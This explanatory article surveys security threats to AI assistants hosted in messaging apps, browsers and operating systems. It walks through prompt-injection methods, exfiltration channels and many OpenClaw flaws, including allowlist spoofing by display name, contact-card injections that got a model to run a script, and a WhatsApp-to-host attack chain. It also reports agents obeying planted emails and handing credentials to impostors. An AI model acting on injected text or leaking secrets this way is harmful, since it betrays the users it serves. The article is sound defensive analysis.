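# AI assistants inside messaging apps, browsers and operating systems: how the security threats differ

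## What changes when an AI assistant is placed inside another product?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta AI, is a product built on a large language model. This is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many people first used an assistant on its own website. Companies have since added assistants to products people already used, including messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, web browsers, and the operating systems of phones and computers. The product in which a person uses the assistant is its host.

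Placing an AI assistant inside another product changes its surroundings, though the model itself can stay the same. A messaging app adds strangers who can write to the user, a browser adds every website where the user has logged in, and an operating system adds the other apps on the device. Each product therefore gives the assistant a different attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can supply input to a system or affect it.

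### What the model reads, and who wrote it

Most assistants now have tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a request to search the web, open a file or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The result becomes part of the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next words.

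Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", write the context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$. Here $s$ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is data such as web pages, documents and tool results. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ purely as material to work on. Prompt injection breaks that arrangement: the model treats some text as an instruction although it comes from someone with no right to give one. An attacker who wants an outcome $O$ looks for the text $x$ that makes the outcome most likely:

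$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(R,O) = \mathrm{True}\right]$$

$\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context with the attacker's text placed in it, $R$ is the model's response, $V$ is the model's vocabulary of tokens (words and word fragments), and $k$ is the number of tokens in the attacker's text. The formula contains a probability because the same model can respond differently to the same context, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. A blocklist of bad phrases offers little protection because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of only 50 tokens.

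An injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing, and so controls $u$, as when a customer talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor. It is indirect when the attacker is an outsider whose text arrives in $d$. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate, who never uses the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

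Direct and indirect prompt injection both differ from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people who confuse injection with jailbreaking dismiss it as a matter of embarrassing outputs. Indirect injection matters most for assistants inside other products, because the user is normally the victim. In messaging apps, however, the assistant may treat a stranger who messages it as the user if nothing checks the sender's identity.

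### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Programmers have largely fixed the same problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents separately from the command so that the database never executes them. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token.

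Developers label parts of the context as, for example, the user's words or a tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening. In one open model, the style of the text outweighed the label. The probe gave text written like the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when a label marked it as the user's words.

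The same study included 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, and probes work only on models whose internals researchers can access. Still, the result fits what developers see in practice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

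Models do not follow every stray command. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it 0 to 2% of the time. The reason for this resistance is disputed. A model that resists because it identifies the text as coming from a web page should also resist unfamiliar wording. Ye and colleagues think that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks, and they cite other experiments in which human testers who kept adapting their wording succeeded nearly every time.

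OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's own browser, describes prompt injection as unlikely ever to be fully solved, but reports that training against newly found attacks reduces the risk. David C goes further and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them. If models will always be confusable, an assistant's safety depends heavily on which privileges it holds when it reads a stranger's text, and the host product largely determines those privileges.

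### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction does harm only if the assistant can do something the attacker wants. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver the instruction and the external channel to get the data out.

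Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is usually called exfiltration, and some channels for it are easy to overlook. Besides sending an email, an assistant can pass on a stolen password inside a web address, either by loading an image from the attacker's server or by showing the user a link to click. A single tool may also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public issue reports, which anyone may file, read private code, and publish changes.

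Willison lists more than a dozen products where he saw this kind of theft demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. After such a fix, the model can still treat text it reads as instructions. A tool added later can open a new channel, and when users combine tools from different makers, no single vendor can close it.

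The three conditions cover theft, but an attacker may want something else. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for prompt injections against Atlas, and in one demonstration the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The attack needed only untrusted content and a tool that acts in the user's name, and it did damage without leaking any secrets.

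Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth condition. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in a long list of dangers, but an assistant that stores what it reads can indeed take in an instruction one week and act on it the next. Memory seems better understood as loosening the other three conditions, since they no longer need to occur in the same session.

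### Four kinds of host

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant is a contact in a messaging app, and the user chats with it as with a friend. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as assistants that WhatsApp users could reach this way until January 2026. Such an assistant works from what the user sends it and cannot read the user's other chats.

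An assistant that appears as a contact in a messaging app can also have access to much more than the app. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and direct by sending it WhatsApp or Telegram messages. According to Palo Alto Networks, it needs access to the owner's files, passwords and browser cookies to work as designed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) lists the incoming message channel as one of several interfaces open to an attacker, along with add-on "skills", the computer's operating system and the connection to the model provider.

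An assistant that reads a user's messages can see more than a contact in the same app can. Someone who asks OpenClaw to go through their Telegram messages and list what needs doing gives it access to everything anyone has sent them there. Encryption between sender and recipient does not prevent this, because the assistant needs the decrypted text to do the job.

In a browser, the assistant sits in a sidebar or an extension beside the page. A browser is called agentic if its assistant can read pages and act on them. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, for example, views pages, clicks and types as the user would, in sessions where the user may already be logged in. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content, but the policy does not restrict an assistant that can view both sites' tabs.

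An operating-system assistant draws on many apps at once. Chung and Badhe (2026), who work at Google, describe in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* a meeting assistant that combines calendar details, email, drafts and facts it has inferred from them. A user may have allowed each app to hold some of this information without expecting anything to combine it.

### Who runs the assistant

The host product's owner may run the assistant itself, as Meta does with Meta AI in WhatsApp and Google does with Gemini on Android, or an outside company may run it through whatever interface the owner allows. Regulators have been disputing this division on competition grounds, and their decisions affect security because they determine how much of the host an outside company may access.

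Outside assistants reached WhatsApp users through the interface that businesses use to message customers. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms to exclude general-purpose assistants, with effect from 15 January 2026 for those already there, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. Meta AI kept its icon, its place in the search bar and its use inside group chats. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rivals while an antitrust investigation runs (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

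The equivalent dispute over Android involves deeper access to the host. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a law firm's account, describes measures of July 2026 that require Google to open features such as voice activation, and the permissions needed to act inside other apps, to competing assistants. Google has appealed. If the measures stand, an outside assistant on Android could hold privileges close to Gemini's, and users' security would then also depend on that assistant's developer.

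### Five questions for comparing hosts

1. **Who can put text in front of the assistant?** *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) has a useful name for the typical attacker, "untrusted-but-admitted": a member of a group chat, an email sender or the author of a web page, whose words arrive through a channel that the owner switched on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adds that an assistant in a group channel may process messages that nobody addressed to it.
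2. **Whose accounts can it use?** An assistant with an account of its own can do little in the user's name. One that works inside the user's logged-in sessions can do most of what the user can, which is why OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas agent logged out when a task allows it.
3. **How can data leave?** Replies, links, images, web requests, emails and posts all count, and so does any app that the assistant can operate.
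4. **Which companies see the traffic?** The host's owner, the assistant's provider and the model's supplier may be one firm or three. Running the model on the device does not settle the matter, since the assistant may pass some requests to a cloud service. Chung and Badhe treat the platform's owner as semi-trusted. They assume that it does not steal on purpose, because a malicious maker of an operating system could read everything anyway, and they audit its defaults, data retention and updates.
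5. **Who can repair a flaw?** The model's developer can retrain it, the assistant's provider can remove a tool or close a channel, and the host's owner can change what it exposes. For software that people run themselves, a fix helps only those who install it.

### One request, five places

Suppose a user comes back from a week away and asks an assistant, "Summarise what I missed." That week, an attacker sent a message that included a request, addressed to any assistant that might read it, for the user's tax documents.

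An assistant on a standalone chat website cannot summarise the user's messages until the user pastes them in. If one of those messages contains an attacker's injected instructions, the assistant can disclose only what is in the conversation, its memory or any service the user has connected. Much the same is true when the assistant is a contact in a messaging app and the user forwards the week's chat to it. But if that contact is OpenClaw, the computer it controls may hold the user's tax documents, which makes the same forwarded message far more dangerous.

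When an assistant has access to a user's messages, the user no longer chooses what it reads. It reads an attacker's text alongside private conversations, and it may be able to send messages as the user. The same threat arises in a browser when the assistant opens the user's webmail. OpenAI describes a similar hypothetical in which an agent, asked to summarise unread email, reads a malicious message and forwards tax documents to the attacker. On a phone, the attacker does not need an inbox. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of Android agents that read the screen through the phone's accessibility service, lists notifications, calendar descriptions, notes and contact fields among the places that can contain an outsider's instructions.

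A zero-click attack needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use, such as asking for a summary. Damianakis and Psounis cite a confirmed case, EchoLeak, which could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Host | Who can put text in front of it | Whose accounts it can use | How data can leave | Which companies see the traffic | Who can repair a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chat website | The user; authors of anything the user pastes, uploads or has it look up | Its own, plus services the user has connected | Links and images in replies; web requests | The assistant's provider | The assistant's provider |
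| Contact in a messaging app | Anyone whose messages it accepts; authors of forwarded messages | Its own; the owner's computer if it fronts for a program like OpenClaw | Replies; links; web requests; any tools behind it | The messaging platform, as far as encryption allows; the assistant's provider; the model's supplier | The assistant's provider; the platform for the channel |
| Reader of the user's messages | Anyone who can message the user or post in a shared group | The user's messaging account | Messages sent as the user; links; web requests | The same companies, which may now receive other people's messages too | The assistant's developer; the owner, if self-run, by updating |
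| Browser sidebar or extension | Authors of any page, email or document it opens; sometimes other extensions | Every site where the user has logged in | Emails, forms, posts; any address the browser loads | The assistant's provider; the sites it acts on | The maker of the browser or extension |
| Operating-system assistant | Senders of notifications, messages and invitations; authors of documents and pages | Apps on the device, within its permissions | Any app it can operate; cloud requests | The system's maker; any cloud service it uses; an outside provider, if there is one | The system's maker, by update; app makers for their own apps |

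The entry about other extensions comes from a case reported in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm Manifold Security found that another installed extension could fake a user's click and trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

Real products often fit more than one row. An OpenClaw installation that takes instructions over WhatsApp, reads the owner's Telegram and controls a browser fits three. An attacker can then send text in through the most open of these channels and take data out through either of the others.

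## How does an assistant on a messaging app know who is giving it orders?

When a message reaches an assistant through WhatsApp or Telegram, the language model receives text and cannot check who typed it. Ordinary software has to check the sender before the model reads the message, by comparing the sender's account with a list of accounts that may give orders. OpenClaw has the fullest public record of how this check fails, because its code is public and many security researchers have read it.

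OpenClaw started as a WhatsApp tool. The first entry in its version history, from 24 November 2025, calls it Warelay, a "WhatsApp Relay" (Willison, 2026). It was later called CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before taking its present name on 29 January 2026. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, says its appeal is that owners host it themselves, which keeps their data on a machine they chose, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Self-hosting also means the owner has to decide who may write to the assistant.

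### From a chat message to a command

Suppose the owner asks her assistant on Telegram, "Which invoices in my documents folder are still unpaid?" *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* describes the route such a message takes.

OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each messaging platform, and incoming messages reach it first. The adapter either checks the platform for new messages at intervals or receives each one as a web request from the platform, known as a webhook. It compares the sender with the allowlist for that platform and should drop the message if there is no match. It then works out a session key, which determines the stored conversation that the message joins, and hands the message to the gateway.

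The gateway is the program at the centre of OpenClaw. It queues messages, connects the adapters to the agent runtime (the part that works with the model), and handles the owner's control page and any other devices the owner has linked. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, regard it as a key trust boundary because access decisions and routing for every channel take place there.

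The runtime builds the model's context from the owner's standing instructions, the instruction files of installed skills, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model replies with a tool call. The runtime handles simple file reads itself. If the tool call is for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the request goes back through the gateway to a process on the owner's computer. That process compares the command with a list of permitted commands, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it. The command runs either in a container (an environment with its own restricted set of files) or directly on the computer. The answer returns to Telegram by the same route.

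The assistant relies mostly on the adapter to identify who sent a request. Later checks mainly concern the command, so if the adapter admits the wrong person, the rest of the system handles that person's request much as it would the owner's.

### Pairing and group chats

Anyone who knows a WhatsApp number or finds a Telegram bot can try to message it. According to VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, OpenClaw's documentation advises owners to admit senders through an allowlist or through pairing, in which the owner approves a new sender. In *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, an online discussion of a flaw in the pairing command, a commenter who appears to be one of the project's maintainers says that OpenClaw's default setting on Telegram blocks unknown senders before they can run any command.

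The flaw arose because OpenClaw also uses pairing for devices that want to connect to the gateway. A sender with ordinary access could approve a waiting device that had asked for administrator rights, which the sender did not have. The commenter called the practical risk very low when one person uses the assistant alone. That seems right, since the owner is then the only permitted sender, but the same reasoning does not apply to a family or an office that shares one assistant.

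*Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related error disclosed by the security company Cyera. OpenClaw reserves some tools for the owner, but it identified the owner by a label that the requesting program attached to each request. Another program on the same machine could therefore falsely label its requests as the owner's. Since version 2026.4.22, OpenClaw has issued separate credentials to owners and non-owners and used the credential to determine the label.

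In a group chat the adapter has to decide whether the assistant should listen to this group and whether this member may instruct it. OpenClaw has got both decisions wrong at times:

- On Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app, the adapter recognised permitted groups by name, so a different group with the same name could reach the assistant.
- On Twitch, the live-streaming site, OpenClaw did not enforce its allowlist, and unauthorised people in the chat could set the assistant to work. The security company AISLE lists this flaw among its own findings.

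Even if an assistant correctly checks who is giving it orders, people without permission to instruct it can still write text that it reads. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt. Anyone able to edit the topic could therefore write in the most trusted part of the context. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.3.

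An order may even come from another conversation with the same assistant, since OpenClaw lets one conversation send a request to another. Model providers expect turns to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored the request as a user's turn. The model in the second conversation could not tell the owner's requests from those sent by a conversation that an attacker had influenced. *A Security Analysis*, a paper from Texas A&M University, explains that OpenClaw now records where each such turn came from and adds a short note for the model.

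### What 470 advisories show

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with advice on fixing it. The Texas A&M researchers sorted all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the system that contained the flaw. They compared the result with a snapshot from February.

| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | To 15 April |
|---|---|---|
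| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel interface (the adapters) | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command approval | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Carrying out tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model's context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The researchers examined the 35 February advisories on the channel interface more closely. In 13 of them, the adapter recognised permitted senders by a name that the sender could change. Ten concerned webhooks. A webhook is a web request, which an attacker can also send, so platforms sign theirs with a secret shared with the receiver. An adapter that skips the signature check may accept a forged message bearing any sender's name. The adapters for two telephone services, Twilio and Telnyx, had such gaps. In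 the Twilio adapter, the gap was an option that the documentation described as "less secure". The remaining 12 advisories covered adapters that leaked credentials or passed hostile content to the model.

The same mistakes recurred because OpenClaw's developers wrote 15 adapters separately, each to fit one platform's conventions, with no shared code for checking identity. The researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. The evidence for this is good, since every affected platform already documented which identifier was permanent. On Telegram, the developers had written a test confirming that the assistant accepted senders by username, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

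Advisory counts are weaker evidence of how dangerous each part is. The same error can produce five advisories if it appears in five adapters, but only one if it is in a shared component. The counts also do not measure attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* includes a March 2026 assessment that lists no known exploitation of the Telegram username flaw.

The totals depend on how hard people were looking. A single coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and the next 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, by the Chinese security company 360, puts the total at more than 535 by 11 May. If the two counts are comparable, the total rose by roughly 65 in almost four weeks, a much slower pace than in February. The code may have improved, or researchers may have moved on to other projects.

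The 11 advisories for the model's context are the easiest figure to misread, because when a model follows a stranger's instruction there is often no faulty line of code to repair, and a project's rules may exclude such reports. The totals also can't be used for a comparison with assistants that companies run on their own servers, because a company can fix flaws in those assistants without publishing anything.

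### Trusting a name that anyone can take

Messaging platforms give every account a permanent identifier and usually let the user choose a display name. Someone writing an allowlist will naturally enter the display name, because that is what the app shows.

Suppose Alice runs OpenClaw for herself in her company's Slack workspace and puts "alice" on the allowlist. Her colleague Bob changes his display name to "alice", which requires no special rights. The next time OpenClaw starts, its Slack adapter looks up "alice", finds Bob's account, and records his permanent ID as permitted. From then on the adapter checks each sender's permanent ID, so Bob's messages are accepted even if he changes his name back. The assistant may ignore Alice, or it may accept orders from both of them without her knowing.

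VPN Central describes this sequence, in which the error happens at start-up. *CVE-2026-53823*, by the security testing company SecureLayer7, describes an adapter that compares display names as each message arrives. Bob would then have to keep the false name for as long as he used the assistant. In both versions he needs only an ordinary account in the workspace and the name of one permitted person.

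Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found this flaw in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. According to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), he used an AI-driven tool that studied OpenClaw's past vulnerabilities and searched for the same patterns elsewhere in the code. One of the tool's detectors produced all five findings. IANS calls the flaws critical, but the published advisories rate them high, one level below critical.

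OpenClaw fixed the Slack flaw in version 2026.5.3 (OSV, *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*, 2026) and the Discord flaw in version 2026.5.7 (NVD, *CVE-2026-53849*, 2026). Discord and Matrix had already appeared among the 13 name-matching advisories from February. The earlier repairs may have corrected the check on each message but missed the lookup at start-up. That would fit VPN Central's account, but no published analysis confirms it.

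The remedy is to put permanent account IDs on the allowlist. The Slack adapter now accepts only IDs by default, and owners who want to match names must turn on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". The change could lock out owners whose existing lists contain names. For Telegram, the developers therefore added a repair tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each listed username and rewrites the list. However, the tool can only find the account that holds the username today. If a trusted contact had given up the name and a stranger had since claimed it, the repair would make the stranger's access permanent.

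### Orders inside a shared contact

A permanent ID shows which account sent a message, but the account's owner may not have written everything in it. In *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, Yohann Sillam, a researcher at the security company Imperva, exploited this with contact cards, which people often share on WhatsApp.

In Sillam's scenario, the attacker sends the victim a contact and gives them a reason to pass it to the assistant, such as looking up the contact's business. The victim is the assistant's owner, so the message correctly passes the allowlist check. OpenClaw turns the contact into text for the model. It enclosed the name and number in angle brackets, but a contact's name can also contain angle brackets. An attacker could therefore write a name that appeared to end the contact and continue as ordinary text, which the model could not reliably distinguish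 from the owner's words. The owner saw nothing unusual because the app displays only the start of a long name.

The attack also worked through the name in a vCard, a standard file format for contacts, and the label on a shared location. In each case the model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded and ran a harmless script from a server that the researchers controlled. When they hid a similar instruction in a picture, the model did not follow it. Imperva's explanation is that developers have trained models against the well-known picture attack, while few training examples involve contact cards. This is a reasonable guess, and it agrees with the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that models mostly recognise familiar attacks. Imperva tested one model and gives no success rates, so its results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

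OpenClaw already marked web pages as untrusted when it passed them to the model, but not contacts or locations. Since version 2026.4.23, it has sent contact and location names and labels separately, as untrusted data. This blocks the bracket trick, but the model still reads the text and may still act on it. Imperva saw that other assistants, which it does not name, also turn message objects into plain text.

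An assistant can obey an impostor even when it has been told to check who is asking. Varonis, another security company, built an OpenClaw assistant, connected it to a mailbox of invented business messages, and instructed it to verify senders before acting (The Hacker News, 2026). When an outsider posed as a team leader in an emergency and asked for access details, the assistant sent passwords and keys. It also provided the records of 247 invented companies in response to a routine-sounding request for a customer list.

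The same assistant handled technical tricks better. It withheld real credentials from a fake gift-card page and stopped before granting access to a suspicious app. Four simulations are too few to give a failure rate. In the two data leaks, though, the assistant had been instructed to check identity and acted before doing so, which shows that such an instruction cannot replace software that does the check.

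### From a WhatsApp message to the owner's computer

If the model accepts a stranger's order, the command checks and the container should limit the damage. Security researcher Chinmohan Nayak reported that three flaws in these protections together let an outsider's WhatsApp message run code on the computer that hosts OpenClaw, according to The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026).

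Two of the flaws were in a filter that OpenClaw applies before it runs a command. Programs take some settings from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to them. Certain settings make a program load or run additional code, and OpenClaw blocked an incomplete list of the dangerous ones. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-62199* describes a filter that missed variables affecting how a program starts. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-62200* describes one that allowed abuse of a feature of Git, which developers use to copy and track code. These are very probably Nayak's two flaws, because they affect the same component and were fixed in the same version.

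The remaining flaw was in the container. OpenClaw blocked the container from accessing certain folders on the computer, including those that hold login keys and cloud credentials, but it did not block their parent folders. An attacker who could attach a parent folder could read everything in the blocked folders inside it. Another parent folder exposed the control connection of Docker, the software that runs the containers, and through it the whole computer. The Texas A&M researchers describe a February repair to the same container that included a check on parent folders. Either that check did not cover this case or a later change removed it.

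OpenClaw fixed all three flaws in version 2026.6.6. Its maintainers say the practical effect depends on the owner's configuration and on whether less trusted people can reach the affected features. That is a fair caveat, because the attack works only if the adapter lets the message in, the model complies, and the owner has left command execution available to chats. An owner who admits only their own account is much safer, though a forwarded message or a contact card could still bring in hostile text.

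Nayak's chain is more worrying than Claw Chain, the four flaws that Cyera disclosed in May, because Nayak's attack starts with a message. An attacker using Claw Chain first had to get code running inside OpenClaw's sandbox, its restricted area for running tools.

### Reaching the gateway without a chat

An attacker who can connect directly to the gateway does not need to go through an adapter. The gateway identifies its owner by a token, a secret string that the control page stores and sends when it connects. Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, found a way to steal the token with one click. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes the flaw. RCE stands for remote code execution, the ability to run code on someone else's computer.

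The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the token. An attacker could therefore put their own server's address in a link and collect the token when the owner clicked it.

A stolen token worked even on the many gateways that owners had set to accept connections only from the same computer. The attacker's web page ran in the owner's browser on that computer, and the gateway did not check which website had opened a connection. The page could log in with the token, turn off requests for the owner's approval, and run commands outside the container. According to The Hacker News, Levin thinks users might wrongly expect the container and approvals to protect them from this attack. The designers meant these safeguards to contain a misbehaving model, and someone with the owner's token can turn them off. OpenClaw fixed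 the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

Some gateways were open to the internet without any such trick. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard reported tens of thousands of misconfigured OpenClaw installations that anyone online could reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. This doesn't mean that anyone broke into them, but those running old versions were at real risk because code for exploiting three serious flaws was already public. The same month, MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, included exposed control interfaces in its investigation of OpenClaw. The Dutch data protection authority later advised people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on any system that holds sensitive data.

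## What does the messaging platform see and do with the assistant's messages?

An allowlist keeps strangers from giving the assistant orders, but the owner's messages still pass through a company such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Depending on the arrangement, that company may be able to read the messages, open the links in them, or block the assistant.

### Where end-to-end encryption stops

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message using keys that only the devices in the conversation hold. The company's servers pass the scrambled text along and can record who wrote to whom and when, but they cannot read the messages. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption by default for personal chats. Telegram encrypts ordinary chats only between each device and Telegram's servers, which can read them. Its optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, but bots cannot join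 them.

End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit, but an assistant is one of the ends, so some computer has to hold the decrypted text for the model. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that large models often run on servers, where the provider can normally see what users send.

When a WhatsApp user writes to Meta AI, Meta both carries the message and receives it. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that until May 2026 the company could read people's conversations with its assistant. Meta may also use them to improve its models, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). The user's chats with friends remain encrypted, but the difference is easy to miss because both kinds of chat are in the same app.

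Meta still handles a WhatsApp user's messages when the user chooses another company's assistant. Such an assistant uses the WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta hosts, and Meta's servers decrypt each message before passing it to the business. A contract, rather than encryption, then limits what Meta does with the text. The assistant's operator also reads the text and may send it to a separate company that supplies the model.

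OpenClaw joins the owner's WhatsApp account as a linked device, much as WhatsApp's own desktop app does. Messages are therefore decrypted on the owner's computer, and Meta's servers never hold the plain text. OpenClaw then sends the text to a model provider, unless the owner runs the model locally.

| Arrangement | What the platform can read | What the assistant's operator can read | What the model's provider can read |
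|---|---|---|---|
| Two people chatting on WhatsApp | Who wrote to whom and when | No operator | No model |
| Ordinary chat with Meta AI | Everything | Everything (Meta) | Everything (Meta) |
| Meta AI through Private Processing | By design, no content | By design, no content (Meta) | By design, no content (Meta) |
| Another company's assistant on WhatsApp | The conversation, on the operator's behalf | The conversation | Whatever the operator sends |
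| OpenClaw linked to WhatsApp | Who wrote to whom and when | Everything, on the owner's computer | Whatever OpenClaw sends |
| Telegram bot | The conversation | The conversation | Whatever the operator sends |

Telegram limits what a bot's operator sees in a group. By default, the bot receives little beyond commands and replies meant for it. The operator can turn this limit off, and a bot that is a group administrator receives everything.

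If one member of a WhatsApp group asks for a summary, the other members' words go to the model too. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people turn off features such as mentioning Meta AI in a sensitive chat. It probably doesn't stop a program like OpenClaw from reading the chat on a member's own computer.

### Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise unread messages and suggest wording without Meta reading the messages. The system runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the people who run the machine should not be able to read it. Apple uses a related approach for requests that an iPhone sends to its cloud.

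The user's phone needs some way to know that it has reached a genuine TEE with the right software in it. The processor provides this through attestation. It computes a checksum, called a measurement, of the software it has loaded, and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. When a user asks for a summary, the request goes through these steps:

1. The WhatsApp app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app without identifying the user.
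2. The app connects through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company. The relay knows the user's internet address but cannot read the request, while Meta receives the request without the address.
3. The app compares the TEE's measurement with a public log of approved software, which Cloudflare, another outside company, maintains. It should refuse to continue if they do not match.
4. The app encrypts the chosen messages with a short-lived key that only the phone and the TEE hold.
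5. The model writes the summary inside the TEE and returns it. The TEE does not store the messages.

The relay makes it hard to target a particular person. Meta's routing systems do not have the sender's identity, so a corrupt employee who had compromised one server could not steer that person's requests to it.

Meta hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine the system. NCC Group's experts in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days on it and found a strong privacy design with critical dependencies, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the roles of Fastly and Cloudflare. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in NCC Group's audit and 28 in Trail of Bits'. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists eight of the 28 as high severity.

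Several of the serious findings would have let an attacker get round attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four:

- **Settings loaded too late.** The system read some environment variables after it had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one to load extra code that copied every message, and the measurement would still have looked correct. OpenClaw's command filter missed the same kind of dangerous setting.
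- **Unmeasured hardware descriptions.** The measurement left out tables that tell an operating system which devices a computer has. The software hosting the TEE could have described a fake device with permission to read the TEE's memory.
- **A self-reported patch level.** WhatsApp accepted the security version that the processor's firmware claimed for itself. Compromised old firmware could have lied. The app now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD, which makes the processor.
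- **Attestations without a date.** An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server elsewhere. Each attestation now includes a random number from the phone's connection.

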